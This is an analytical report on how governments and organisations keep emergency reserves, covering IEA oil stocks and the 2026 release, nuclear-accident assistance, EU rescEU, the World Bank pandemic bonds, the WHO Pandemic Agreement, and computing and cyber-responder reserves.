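Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after Arab producers cut their oil exports. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt because they are net exporters.

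The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways to hold emergency oil stocks. A government can own the oil and pay for it from the budget, as the United States does. A special agency can hold it, as in Germany. Or a government can require importers and refiners to keep a minimum in their own tanks, as in Britain. To release oil held by companies, the government lowers the minimum, and the companies decide how much to sell.

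IEA members review one another's emergency response systems every five years, but the agency cannot fine a country that holds too little oil. Australia's stocks fell below the required 90 days of net imports in 2012 and stayed there for years.

The founding treaty also contained an automatic trigger. If the members' oil supply fell by 7 percent, they would cut consumption, draw on their stocks and share out the remaining oil, unless a special majority voted not to. They have never used it. In 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the price of oil more than doubled, but the members' shortage stayed below 7 percent. In 1984 they agreed on a looser method, under which they consult quickly in any serious disruption and decide together whether to release stocks. They have released stocks together six times, in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

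Under this method, IEA staff estimate how much supply the market has lost and how much commercial stocks and spare production could replace. Governments are supposed to finish consulting within a couple of days. Each member should then contribute in proportion to its oil consumption. The duty to hold stocks is permanent, and outsiders can check compliance between emergencies, but every release needs a new decision.

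### The release of March 2026

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait in 2025. By 11 March, exports through it were below a tenth of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). The IEA's 32 member governments met on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the 182.7 million in its two 2022 releases combined.

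On 19 March the IEA (2026) published each country's offer. The percentages below are shares of the 426-million-barrel total.

| Country | Million barrels | Share | Country | Million barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 40.4% | Austria | 2.4 | 0.6% |
| Japan | 79.8 | 18.7% | Czech Republic | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| Canada | 23.6 | 5.5% | Sweden | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 22.5 | 5.3% | Greece | 2.0 | 0.5% |
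| Germany | 19.5 | 4.6% | Portugal | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| France | 14.6 | 3.4% | Finland | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| Britain | 14.0 | 3.3% | Ireland | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| Türkiye | 11.7 | 2.7% | New Zealand | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Spain | 11.6 | 2.7% | Denmark | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Italy | 10.0 | 2.3% | Lithuania | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Poland | 7.5 | 1.8% | Norway | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Hungary | 6.1 | 1.4% | Belgium | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Netherlands | 5.4 | 1.3% | Estonia | 0.3 | 0.1% |
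| Australia | 4.8 | 1.1% | Latvia | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Mexico | 3.9 | 0.9% | Luxembourg | 0.1 | under 0.1% |

Two members, Slovakia and Switzerland, are not on the list. The Canadian and Mexican contributions came from extra production. The rule about consumption evidently allowed contributions to vary widely. Japan uses well under a tenth of the oil that IEA members consume but offered almost a fifth of the total, while Belgium uses considerably more oil than Hungary but offered a twentieth as much. Some of these figures were provisional. Despite the differences, no government seems to have held up the release by insisting on an exact formula, as the Soviet Union did over military contributions in 1947.

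The IEA's Asian members began releasing oil on 16 March, five days after the decision, according to Al-Monitor's *IEA's Asian members begin deploying emergency oil reserves* (2026). The IEA (2026) had expected American and European stocks to be available only from the end of the month, but the first American shipments left on 20 March, nine days after the decision.

The rest took much longer. Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* put the total at about 164 million barrels in mid-May. The total reached 300 million at the end of July, 142 days after the decision, an average of 2.1 million barrels a day. In early March, flows through the strait had fallen by more than 18 million barrels a day. The total was 349 million in early November, and the IEA expected it to reach about 420 million by the end of February 2027, almost a year after the decision, according to Boursorama's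 *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer* (2026).

The March decision let each country choose a timetable to suit its national circumstances, so governments had not missed a deadline. There were also decent reasons for the slow pace. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow* explains that Japan and South Korea had found other crude by July. Most of the unreleased oil was crude, while the market was running short of refined products such as diesel. In the United States, buyers had taken only about half of the first 86 million barrels on offer, according to Bloomberg Government's *First US Oil Barrels From Emergency Release to Hit Market* (2026). The members had promised a number of barrels, which proved a poor measure of what the market needed six months later.

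They did return to the promise when diesel prices hit records in the autumn. President Trump warned he might ban American diesel exports unless other G7 countries sold more of their own stocks. On 7 October the IEA's members agreed to speed up the remaining releases and prioritise diesel. JPMorgan analysts thought a G7 pledge of 100 million barrels a few days earlier was mostly oil already promised in March, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). A week later the IEA's governing board said some members had released more than they had pledged, as reported in Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

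Self-interest probably explains much of this record. Oil trades on a world market, so a government that sells from its reserve lowers prices for its own voters as well as everyone else. It also gets paid. If it lends oil instead, it can get back more than it lent, which isn't true of troops. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026) describes the first American release as a loan of 45.2 million barrels, for which companies must return 55 million.

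Until companies return the oil, the reserve is smaller. The US reserve held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1982*. That is 38 percent of its authorised capacity, and the reserve would be at that level at the start of a second crisis this winter.

### Asking for help after a nuclear accident

Governments wrote the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency within five months of the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. They agreed so quickly partly because the Convention requires little of them. More than 120 states have joined it.

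A state that needs help can ask any other party, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety, and must say what kind of help it wants. A party that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. This is similar to a standby arrangement for troops, with a duty to respond promptly to requests.

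The Convention is much more detailed about what happens once help arrives, which military planners usually had to improvise. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, while the assisting state supervises its own people. Visiting teams get legal immunities. The requesting state handles any lawsuits and compensates the helpers for injuries and lost equipment, unless it has opted out of those terms by declaration. An assisting state can offer help free or ask for repayment, but if it asks, it should consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time after consultation, which gives the assisting state a limited way to recall its teams.

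The IAEA had only loose lists of experts for years, but it now keeps a register of national teams, the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Roughly forty states have registered capabilities such as radiation surveys, searches for lost sources, dose assessment and medical treatment. Each entry follows common technical guidelines, so a country that asks for a survey team knows roughly what it will get. When a request comes in, the IAEA's emergency centre looks for a suitable team and asks its government to help. The states and the IAEA then agree on a written plan that covers tasks, transport and money. Some registered experts work from their own countries, analysing samples or calculating doses.

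The system has worked best for small accidents. In December 2005 a worker at a building site in Chile picked up a radioactive source that had fallen out of an industrial camera and suffered severe burns. Chile asked the IAEA for help, and about two weeks after the accident the man was in a French military hospital that specialises in such injuries, which few countries could have treated themselves. France provided only one bed and some surgeons' time, and requests that small are easy to grant.

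Japan did not invoke the Convention after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the only reactor disaster on the scale of Chernobyl since the Convention was written. The Japanese government arranged most foreign help directly, above all with the United States, and invited monitoring teams from the IAEA. RANET could offer little help with the reactors themselves at the time because its categories mainly concerned radiation outside a plant. The IAEA later added a category for assessing and advising on nuclear installations, but nobody has used it in an accident of that size.

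Ukraine has made the heaviest use of the system. After the Russian invasion of 2022, it sent the IAEA lists of equipment that its nuclear plants and regulators needed. Other states have since provided radiation detectors, generators, vehicles and other equipment in more than a hundred deliveries. Equipment is easier to give than people in a war, and most of the donors already supported Ukraine. The register and the IAEA's staff saved Ukraine and the donors much of the work of matching offers to needs, but they can hardly explain why the donors were willing to give.

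### The EU's pool, and a reserve behind it

The EU has coordinated disaster relief among its members since 2001. A country hit by a flood or an earthquake sends a request to an emergency centre in Brussels, which passes it to other governments, and they reply with offers. In 2014 the EU added a pool of teams and equipment that governments commit in advance, now called the European Civil Protection Pool. Some countries outside the EU also take part.

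A government registers a unit, such as a search-and-rescue team or a set of high-capacity pumps. EU experts certify that it meets common standards and can work with other countries' teams. In return, the EU can pay up to 75 percent of the cost of upgrading the unit and of operating it in a disaster inside the EU. The unit should be available on request, but its government makes the final decision and can refuse to send it because of a domestic emergency or, in exceptional cases, for other serious reasons.

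This works well for a disaster in one place. When earthquakes struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023, European governments offered rescue teams within hours, and more than a thousand rescuers went. The countries that sent them did not need those teams at home that week.

Firefighting aircraft are harder to share, because one heatwave can dry the forests of several countries at once. In 2017 fires killed more than a hundred people in Portugal, while other southern countries, which own most of Europe's firefighting aircraft, were short of planes themselves. Governments were using the recall clause as intended. A larger pool under the same rules would not have helped much, because the extra planes would also have stayed at home.

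The European Commission proposed a reserve of its own that November. Some governments objected that it would reward countries that had spent too little on civil protection, and they did not want the Commission to own or command equipment. The compromise, called rescEU, took effect in March 2019. Member states buy, lease or host the equipment, and the EU pays most or all of the cost. The Commission decides where the equipment goes, in close coordination with the host and the country that asked for help. The host may use it at home only when nobody needs it for an EU operation. The Commission therefore has a call-on right over the equipment, a right that governments have never given an international body over their soldiers.

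EU money makes that right acceptable, because a government that hosts a rescEU plane gets either an aircraft it would not otherwise have had or a payment for keeping one on standby. A defence ministry that promises a battalion to the UN, by contrast, loses part of its own army, as General Ridgway complained in 1947. For the first summers, the rescEU fleet consisted of national planes that governments were paid to keep on standby, because new ones take years to build. In August 2019, within months of the scheme's start, Greece received rescEU aircraft from Italy and Spain.

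### Masks for Italy

COVID-19 strained the pool severely because every member needed the same goods. At the end of February 2020, Italy requested face masks through the emergency centre, but no member state offered any. France requisitioned masks in early March, and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment. The Italian ambassador to the EU complained publicly that no EU country had answered the Commission's call.

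The pool contained very little that could have met the request, since governments had registered teams and machines, and few had large stocks of masks even for their own hospitals. A fuller register would probably have failed too, because each government expected its own hospitals to need whatever it had, and the rules allowed it to decline for that reason. Medical staff arrived a little sooner. In April, Romanian and Norwegian doctors and nurses went to northern Italy, where the outbreak was far worse than in their own countries.

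On 19 March the Commission extended rescEU to medical supplies and offered to pay 90 percent of the cost. Romania and then Germany agreed to host the stocks. The first masks reached Italy, Spain and Croatia in early May, more than two months after Italy's request, and by then supplies were easier to find.

The reserve was also late, for a different reason. The Commission had the legal power and the money, but it had to buy masks in the same market as everybody else. A right to direct supplies is of little use until the supplies are in storage. The EU has since stocked several warehouses with medicines, shelters, generators and protective equipment for chemical and radiological hazards. These stocks cost money every year, whether or not a disaster occurs, and governments are most willing to pay for them just after one.

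### A formula for pandemic money

In 2014, money to fight Ebola in West Africa arrived months too late. The World Bank responded by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which began work in 2017. It was meant to give poor countries cash automatically once an outbreak met certain conditions, without waiting for donors to decide.

Most of the money came from investors. They bought $320 million of bonds from the World Bank, which also arranged $105 million of similar cover through derivatives. Investors earned high interest, paid largely by Japan and Germany. If a qualifying outbreak occurred, they lost some or all of their capital, and the World Bank passed on the money they lost. A separate cash window, financed by donors, could pay smaller sums at a committee's discretion.

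The maximum payout was about $196 million for a coronavirus and $150 million for Ebola and related viruses. Payouts rose in steps with the number of confirmed deaths in developing countries. An Ebola outbreak in two to seven countries would bring $45 million after 250 deaths, $90 million after 750 and the full $150 million after 2,500.

At least two countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank also had to have 20 deaths each. For a coronavirus, twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and a statistical test had to show that cases were still growing. A modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, would check these conditions against figures published by the World Health Organization (WHO).

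An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 exposed the weakness of the formula before COVID-19 did. It killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance paid nothing because almost all of them died in one country. The cash window gave about $60 million because a committee judged that the country needed it.

In 2020 the formula worked exactly as written. Day 0 is the start date that the firm used.

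| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | China reports a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 30 January 2020 | 30 | The WHO declares an international health emergency |
| 1 February | 32 | Deaths in China pass 250 |
| 24 February | 55 | Deaths in China pass 2,500 |
| 27 February | 58 | Deaths in Iran, the second eligible country, pass 20 |
| 24 March | 84 | The twelve weeks end |
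| 31 March | 91 | The outbreak meets the growth test |
| 17 April | 108 | AIR Worldwide announces that all conditions are met |
| 27 April | 118 | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |

By day 58 the virus had killed enough people in enough countries for the full payment. The waiting period added another 26 days, the growth test 7, the calculation 17 and the allocation 10, so just over half of the delay came after the outbreak had met the conditions on deaths and spread. Cases were rising rapidly worldwide in March, but the growth test covered only developing countries, where China's falling numbers offset increases in the others. A first calculation in early April found no qualifying growth.

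When AIR Worldwide made its announcement, the WHO had counted more than two million cases. The money averaged about $3 million per country. The World Bank had already announced up to $12 billion of ordinary emergency finance on 3 March and approved the first projects, in 25 countries, on 2 April. Officials using their own judgement had acted faster than the automatic mechanism and had far more to spend.

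Investors will not insure against an event unless somebody can estimate how often it will happen, and the premium rises with the number of outbreaks likely to qualify. The designers used the twelve-week condition to exclude outbreaks that would end by themselves. Paying on the WHO's declaration would have released the money up to 88 days sooner, but investors would then have depended on the judgement of an organisation that wanted the money paid out. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the result served investors better than patients.

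Investors in the pandemic bonds could not refuse to pay, unlike governments on the UN's standby list in 1994, and the countries received the money. But the payout formula relied on confirmed deaths, which are easy to verify because they come late in an outbreak, weeks after the infections that early money might have prevented. The 7 percent rule for oil had a similar fault in 1979, when it measured the shortage but not the panic over prices. The World Bank let the bonds mature in July 2020, dropped plans for a second issue and closed the facility in 2021.

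### A share of the vaccines

Money was also of limited use to poor countries in 2021 because richer ones had already bought most of the vaccine. The main supplier to COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, was India's largest vaccine manufacturer, and India held back exports that spring to vaccinate its own population. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to reserve supplies before the next pandemic.

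Under the text, reprinted in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), countries that find a dangerous pathogen share samples and genetic data quickly. In return, participating manufacturers sign binding contracts with the WHO. If the WHO's director-general declares a pandemic emergency, they give the WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests as these come off the production line, with a target of 20 percent of output. Manufacturers must donate at least half of that share, or 10 percent of output, and offer the rest of that share to the WHO at affordable prices.

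A company making 100 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 10 million and aim to sell the WHO up to another 10 million. The donation is a firm minimum, but the Agreement allows "flexibility" on the remainder, depending on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, called the target weakly framed. The Agreement sets no percentage for an international health emergency that falls short of a pandemic.

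Taking a share of current production is a sensible response to what happened in 2021, because the WHO would not have to wait for richer customers' orders to be filled first. But a contract with a company does not bind the government of the country where its factory stands. The Agreement says the system should make exports easier, yet in a crisis a government could still restrict them, as India did, and the manufacturer would have a good excuse for not delivering.

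Like Article 43, the Agreement also leaves its most important terms for later. It does not define a "participating manufacturer", so nobody yet knows which companies would have to sign, or when. These terms are left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which the World Health Assembly, the WHO's annual meeting of member states, must adopt before governments can sign the Agreement. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) explains. States that want the Agreement therefore have to finish the annex first, which is an improvement on the Charter, whose members were bound in principle whether or not the details ever followed.

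Negotiators were due to present the annex in May 2026 but could not resolve their main disagreements in time, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). The WHO (2026) reported that the Assembly gave them up to another year, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished early.

The central dispute is about when a company becomes bound. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want a company to sign a contract as soon as it gets access to a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Otherwise, it could download the data, develop a vaccine and negotiate from a strong position during the pandemic. The African Group has gone further, with a model in which states or regions keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with the country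 or a regional hub, and a separate agreement with the WHO on sharing benefits. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said they did not want to depend on charity, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

Countries have nothing left to bargain with once the sequence data they shared are public. The usual argument against requiring contracts is that scientists need the data within hours, and that a contract at every step would slow down the vaccine for everyone. This argument has some force, since researchers designed the first COVID-19 vaccines from a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted openly. At their September 2026 session, the negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States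 proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

The latest session ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, with three more sessions planned between January and March.

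An older arrangement suggests that companies will sign if they need something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccines. Four years later WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories promise the WHO part of their future production. The contracts signed so far cover roughly a tenth of the pandemic flu vaccine those companies would make, but no flu pandemic has tested them. For any other disease, the WHO would currently have to ask for doses after an outbreak began.

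## Reserves of computing power and cyber responders, 2020 to 2026

Computing power ought to be easier to share in an emergency than vaccines, because the owner of a supercomputer can give outside users access over the internet within hours and still has the machine afterwards. In early 2020 nobody had promised any computing time for a pandemic, but by the end of March researchers were using some of the world's fastest computers for free to study the new coronavirus.

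### A consortium in a week

Scientists use supercomputers for calculations too large for ordinary machines, such as simulating how thousands of possible drugs would interact with a virus. By mid-March 2020, several owners had offered theirs. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, invited coronavirus projects on 5 March, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had their own schemes. But a biologist looking for help would have had to approach each separately.

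Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* how they and others brought these offers together. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2020, IBM discussed the idea with laboratories of the U.S. Department of Energy, which had the world's two most powerful supercomputers. IBM's research director, Dario Gil, took it to the White House on 17 March, and President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March. Its website opened the next day. The first application arrived on 24 March, and the first project began on 26 March.

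The members were in effect an ad hoc coalition of computer owners instead of states. They had no contracts, only a simple statement of intent under which each would provide computing and expertise to COVID-19 researchers at no cost. Members were unpaid and took part at their own risk, without liability to one another. None would try to influence or restrict another, and nothing in the terms stopped a member from leaving.

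The organisers built on the application system of XSEDE, a project through which academics already requested time on NSF-funded supercomputers. The system handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Officials contacted XSEDE's head, John Towns, on 19 March, and by 22 March his team had adapted the system for the consortium, whose founders had plenty of machines but no other orderly way to decide who could use them.

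### From an application to a running project

Applicants had to explain how their project could help against COVID-19, why it needed a supercomputer and how much computing it would take. They also had to show that their method was feasible and that they knew how to use such machines. A panel of scientists reviewed each application and recommended the good ones to representatives of the members providing the computers. The representatives matched each project to a machine, either the one the researchers had asked for or another that suited the work.

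The researchers then went through the host's usual approval process, the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The hosts gave these requests priority and typically finished in a day or two, although the organisers had expected this stage to be slow.

The consortium's founding members offered access to more than 300 petaflops of computing power. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Within several months the consortium had 43 members, including institutions in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain, and the systems on offer had a combined power of more than 600 petaflops. The projects used only part of this, and the organisers lacked good data on how much because the consortium had no common accounting system.

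Researchers had submitted 50 applications by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for a permanent successor, reported more than 180 applications by October 2021 and more than 100 projects running or finished. Brase and colleagues later counted over 200 applications and over 115 projects. On either count, more than half of the applications received computing time.

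Some of the work had practical uses. A team at Duke University simulated air flow through a ventilator so that doctors could split one machine between patients with different lungs, and applied for emergency authorisation. A group in Tennessee identified several compounds that inhibited the virus in laboratory tests, two of which had reached clinical trials by the time the organisers wrote. But the organisers call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patients did worst. Medical teams had less experience with supercomputers and trouble getting patient data, and the consortium had few connections to hospitals or emergency agencies, problems that more computing power would not have solved.

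### What the free computing cost

The members donated computing time that their usual users would otherwise have had, so research in other fields, such as modeling galaxies or new materials, had to wait. The National Science and Technology Council thought that such delays might harm the country's long-term competitiveness. It also reported that running the consortium added heavily to staff workloads. Staff will accept that for a while in a pandemic, when everybody shares the sense of urgency, but a reserve cannot count on them to do so for every flood or similar emergency.

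Without contracts, the members had no agreed terms for confidential research or intellectual property, so the consortium supported only open, publishable projects. Brase and colleagues think this probably reduced the consortium's effect on treatments, since companies developing drugs want to protect their results. The same rule would exclude much of the work that governments need in other emergencies, such as tracing a cyberattack or finding weak points in a power grid.

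### The blueprint for a reserve

The blueprint of October 2021 proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, to which government agencies, universities, companies and non-profit bodies would commit computers, software, data and specialists in advance. A permanent program office would recruit these contributors, negotiate agreements with them and keep an application process ready. It would also hold at least one exercise a year, so that the people who run the computers would already know the epidemiologists or hurricane modellers who might need to use them.

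The program office would write criteria for activating the reserve in each kind of foreseeable crisis and for shutting it down afterwards. A separate federal body would approve the activation. If a crisis matched none of the criteria, the office could still ask that body to activate the reserve. This is more flexible than the pandemic bonds' formula, but someone still has to decide during the crisis whether to activate the reserve.

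The blueprint is less clear about whether an owner could refuse. Its model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which American airlines contract to provide planes to the military in return for access to its peacetime transport business. The Pentagon had used this arrangement two months earlier, taking 18 airliners to move people evacuated from Afghanistan. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of seven respondents to a public consultation, wanted an equally firm commitment for computers, with no opt-out for owners whose machines matched an identified need. The blueprint requires a "commitment" from owners in one passage but refers in the next to incentives to "volunteer" part of their resources. It also asks users to plan to release their data and code publicly, which fits badly with its criticism that the consortium could not support sensitive work.

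The National Science and Technology Council estimated that the program office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. The largest cost would be spare capacity, on which each participating agency would spend an extra 20 percent of its computing budget. The agency's own researchers could use this capacity in normal times. In an emergency, the reserve would use a much larger share of each agency's computing capacity.

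Suppose an agency enlarges a computer from 100 units to 120, and an emergency then takes half of it for a year. The usual users are left with 60 units, 40 fewer than before the expansion. They would need two years without an emergency, with the extra 20 units, to make up the loss. If emergencies are rare or short, users gain more computing than they lose, which gives the agency a reason to join that the consortium's members never had. Congress would have to pay for the larger machines.

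### A gas leak and a volcano

On 21 August 2024, almost three years after the blueprint, the reserve's planners held a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of how to respond to an imagined crisis. Twenty experts took part, mostly from federal agencies and national laboratories. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the two scenarios. The morning scenario was a large leak of liquefied natural gas into Chesapeake Bay, on the Atlantic coast. The afternoon scenario was an eruption of Mount Rainier, in Washington State, and the participants considered what they would need one week and six months later.

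They expected to solve the technical problems of linking different agencies' computers and data fairly quickly, but getting legal authority to share them could take months, even in a crisis, and might require a new law or a presidential order. According to the participants' written notes, NASA would need emergency authority to admit users who were not already in its systems, and the National Institutes of Health would need it to open restricted medical data. Only people with security clearances could use the Defense Department's supercomputers. One note called for changing the founding documents of research computing centres to make clear that their mission includes emergencies.

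Existing laws would help in some cases. Once the president declares a disaster, the Stafford Act allows the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assign tasks to other agencies. The Economy Act lets agencies buy services from one another. But an agency might still need a separate agreement to share data or lend experts, and participants warned that these agreements take a long time. Participants disagreed about whether agencies should sign them with one another or with the reserve.

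The participants had also not settled what the reserve was for. Federal authorities are usually dealing with more than a dozen declared emergencies at once, and the reserve could not respond to all of them. It was also unclear whether it should support research, such as predicting a volcano's effect on the climate, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. The choice affects readiness considerably, because a climate study can wait a few days for a computer but an evacuation plan may be useless by then.

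The exercise is good evidence about the agencies' legal problems, since the participants included people who would have to deal with them, but it is much weaker evidence about the reserve as a whole. The organisers left out private companies at this stage, so the exercise could not show whether cloud providers would commit machines or on what terms. Nobody tried to move an actual calculation between computers either.

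### The pilot office in 2026

By the time of the exercise, the reserve had a pilot program office with members from the Defense Department, the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and NSF. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still describes the office as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid access. The latest activity it lists is a workshop in March 2025, and it mentions no committed machines, agreements with providers or second exercise. Five years after the blueprint, the United States appears to have only a group planning the reserve.

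Over the same period NSF built a different programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers and data from government and from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, and NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). It supports ordinary research and is not a crisis reserve, but it keeps providers and an application process in regular use. The consortium depended on this kind of everyday system in 2020.

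### Cyber responders under contract

An organisation under a serious cyberattack needs specialists to find out how the attackers got in, remove them and restore its systems. Most of these specialists work for private companies. The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve hires such companies in advance, so that governments can call on them during an attack.

The legal basis of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve is the Cyber Solidarity Act, *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which took effect in February 2025. That August, the European Commission signed an agreement giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve, according to the Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). The money covers three years, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*.

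The reserve had 47 companies by June 2026, according to *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). All of them had passed a check, described in ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, on who ultimately controls them. The check is meant to keep foreign-controlled firms away from sensitive systems. It narrows the choice, since several of the best-known response firms are American, but the Act allows exceptions if European companies can't supply the necessary skills and the security risk is proportionate.

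A hospital or power company has to request help from the reserve through its national cyber authorities, which must already be doing what they can. The authorities send ENISA a request explaining who is affected, what help they need and what they have tried. ENISA decides, and must answer within 48 hours. EU institutions apply through their own cybersecurity service.

If several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission weigh the severity of each attack, the importance of the victim and the risk that the damage will spread across borders. When two requests rank equally, a request from a member state takes priority over one from an EU institution or a non-EU country.

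Unlike the Battlegroups, the reserve can answer a member state's request without any other government's approval. Governments can accept this more easily because the EU pays for the reserve, as it does for rescEU, and because none of them has to give up its own specialists.

The 48-hour limit applies only to ENISA's answer. The Act requires companies to be able to start "within a short timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of hours, so their actual readiness depends on the individual contracts. Its selection criteria also don't cover what a company should do if its private customers need the same specialists that day, which would be likely in a widespread attack.

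### Unused hours

A government that pays responders to stand by may get nothing for its money if no emergency occurs. To avoid this, the Cyber Solidarity Act lets the EU convert unused response services from its Cybersecurity Reserve into preventive work, such as training or exercises. Each company must state its conditions for the conversion when it bids. The EU also relaxed its budget rules so that unspent money for the reserve carries over automatically to the following year.

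Converting reserve hours to preventive work makes the reserve easier to justify in a quiet year and may reduce the number of successful attacks. It could also leave ENISA short of hours if a major attack comes late in a contract period, after most of them have been converted. The agency therefore has to judge how long to hold some back.

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has few responders to spare. Its budget averages €12 million a year. If a specialist costs €1,500 a day, that buys at most 8,000 days a year, roughly the work of 36 full-time staff, for 27 member states, the EU's institutions and some neighbours. An ENISA tender for three companies to serve nine member states is capped at €18 million over four years, or €500,000 per country per year. These sums can pay for help with a few serious attacks, but in a continent-wide emergency most victims would have to rely on their own contractors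 and national teams.

### Moldova, Ukraine and an exercise

Countries outside the EU can use the reserve if they have joined the EU's digital funding programme on terms that include it. The governments in the Council of the EU must first approve each country, for up to a year at a time, and the Commission then assesses its requests. The approval depends partly on the EU's overall relations with the country, so access still involves a political decision, but governments make it before an attack.

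The Council approved cyber support for Ukraine in less than the eight weeks the Act normally allows. The draft decision was dated 18 May 2026, and the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) announced on 15 June that the Council had agreed.

It is hard to tell how much anyone has used the reserve. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*, Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited from it as of May 2026, though this may mean only that Moldova was eligible. ENISA told the same reporter that it could not disclose services or users. Victims have good reasons to want secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether help came on time. The Commission must publish its first evaluation by 5 February 2027, which must cover both the average time taken to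 respond and deploy and the share of services converted to other work.

Cyber Europe 2026, a large exercise organised by ENISA, simulated attacks that stopped cargo in ports and trains at borders. For the first time, participants had to follow the procedure for activating the reserve, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. This was a useful test of the procedure, but it cannot show whether 47 companies would have enough people free in a real crisis.

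### Gifts, contracts and legal duties

Computers and specialists can be kept on call for emergencies, including AI incidents, through donations, advance payment or legal requirements.

| | Donated | Contracted | Legally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | COVID-19 computing consortium | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Oil that governments make companies store |
| Can the owner refuse? | Yes | Not without breaching the contract | Not without breaking the law |
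| Who bears the cost? | The owner and its usual users | The public buyer, even in quiet years | The owner, and usually its customers |
| When is it least reliable? | In a long or unpopular emergency | When every customer calls at once | When the owner is in another country |

Donated capacity was by far the fastest to arrange. The consortium took about a week to set up, whereas the Commission proposed the cybersecurity reserve in April 2023 and needed more than two years to get it running. But the pandemic was an unusually good cause for donors because it threatened everyone, the work carried little danger and the companies got favourable publicity. Fewer donors might volunteer if a government needed computers to investigate an attack by a foreign state or a failure at a competitor.

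Contracts suit work that donors avoid, because the parties can settle confidentiality, liability and payment beforehand. The EU's Act requires liability terms in every agreement between a responder and the authority it helps, based on templates from ENISA. The consortium's members, by contrast, had agreed to take part at their own risk. But contracts cannot create more specialists. A company that has sold the same team to several customers cannot send it to all of them at once, just as a government cannot send one battalion to all three organisations with which it has listed it.

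No government appears to have set up a reserve of computing power by legal order. The United States could probably require companies to provide some under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put certain government contracts first. Participants in the 2024 exercise listed this law among the possible authorities, and one note suggested nationalising computing resources. An order under the Act would displace paying customers, some of which might be hospitals or banks dealing with the same emergency, and would reach only companies under American jurisdiction.

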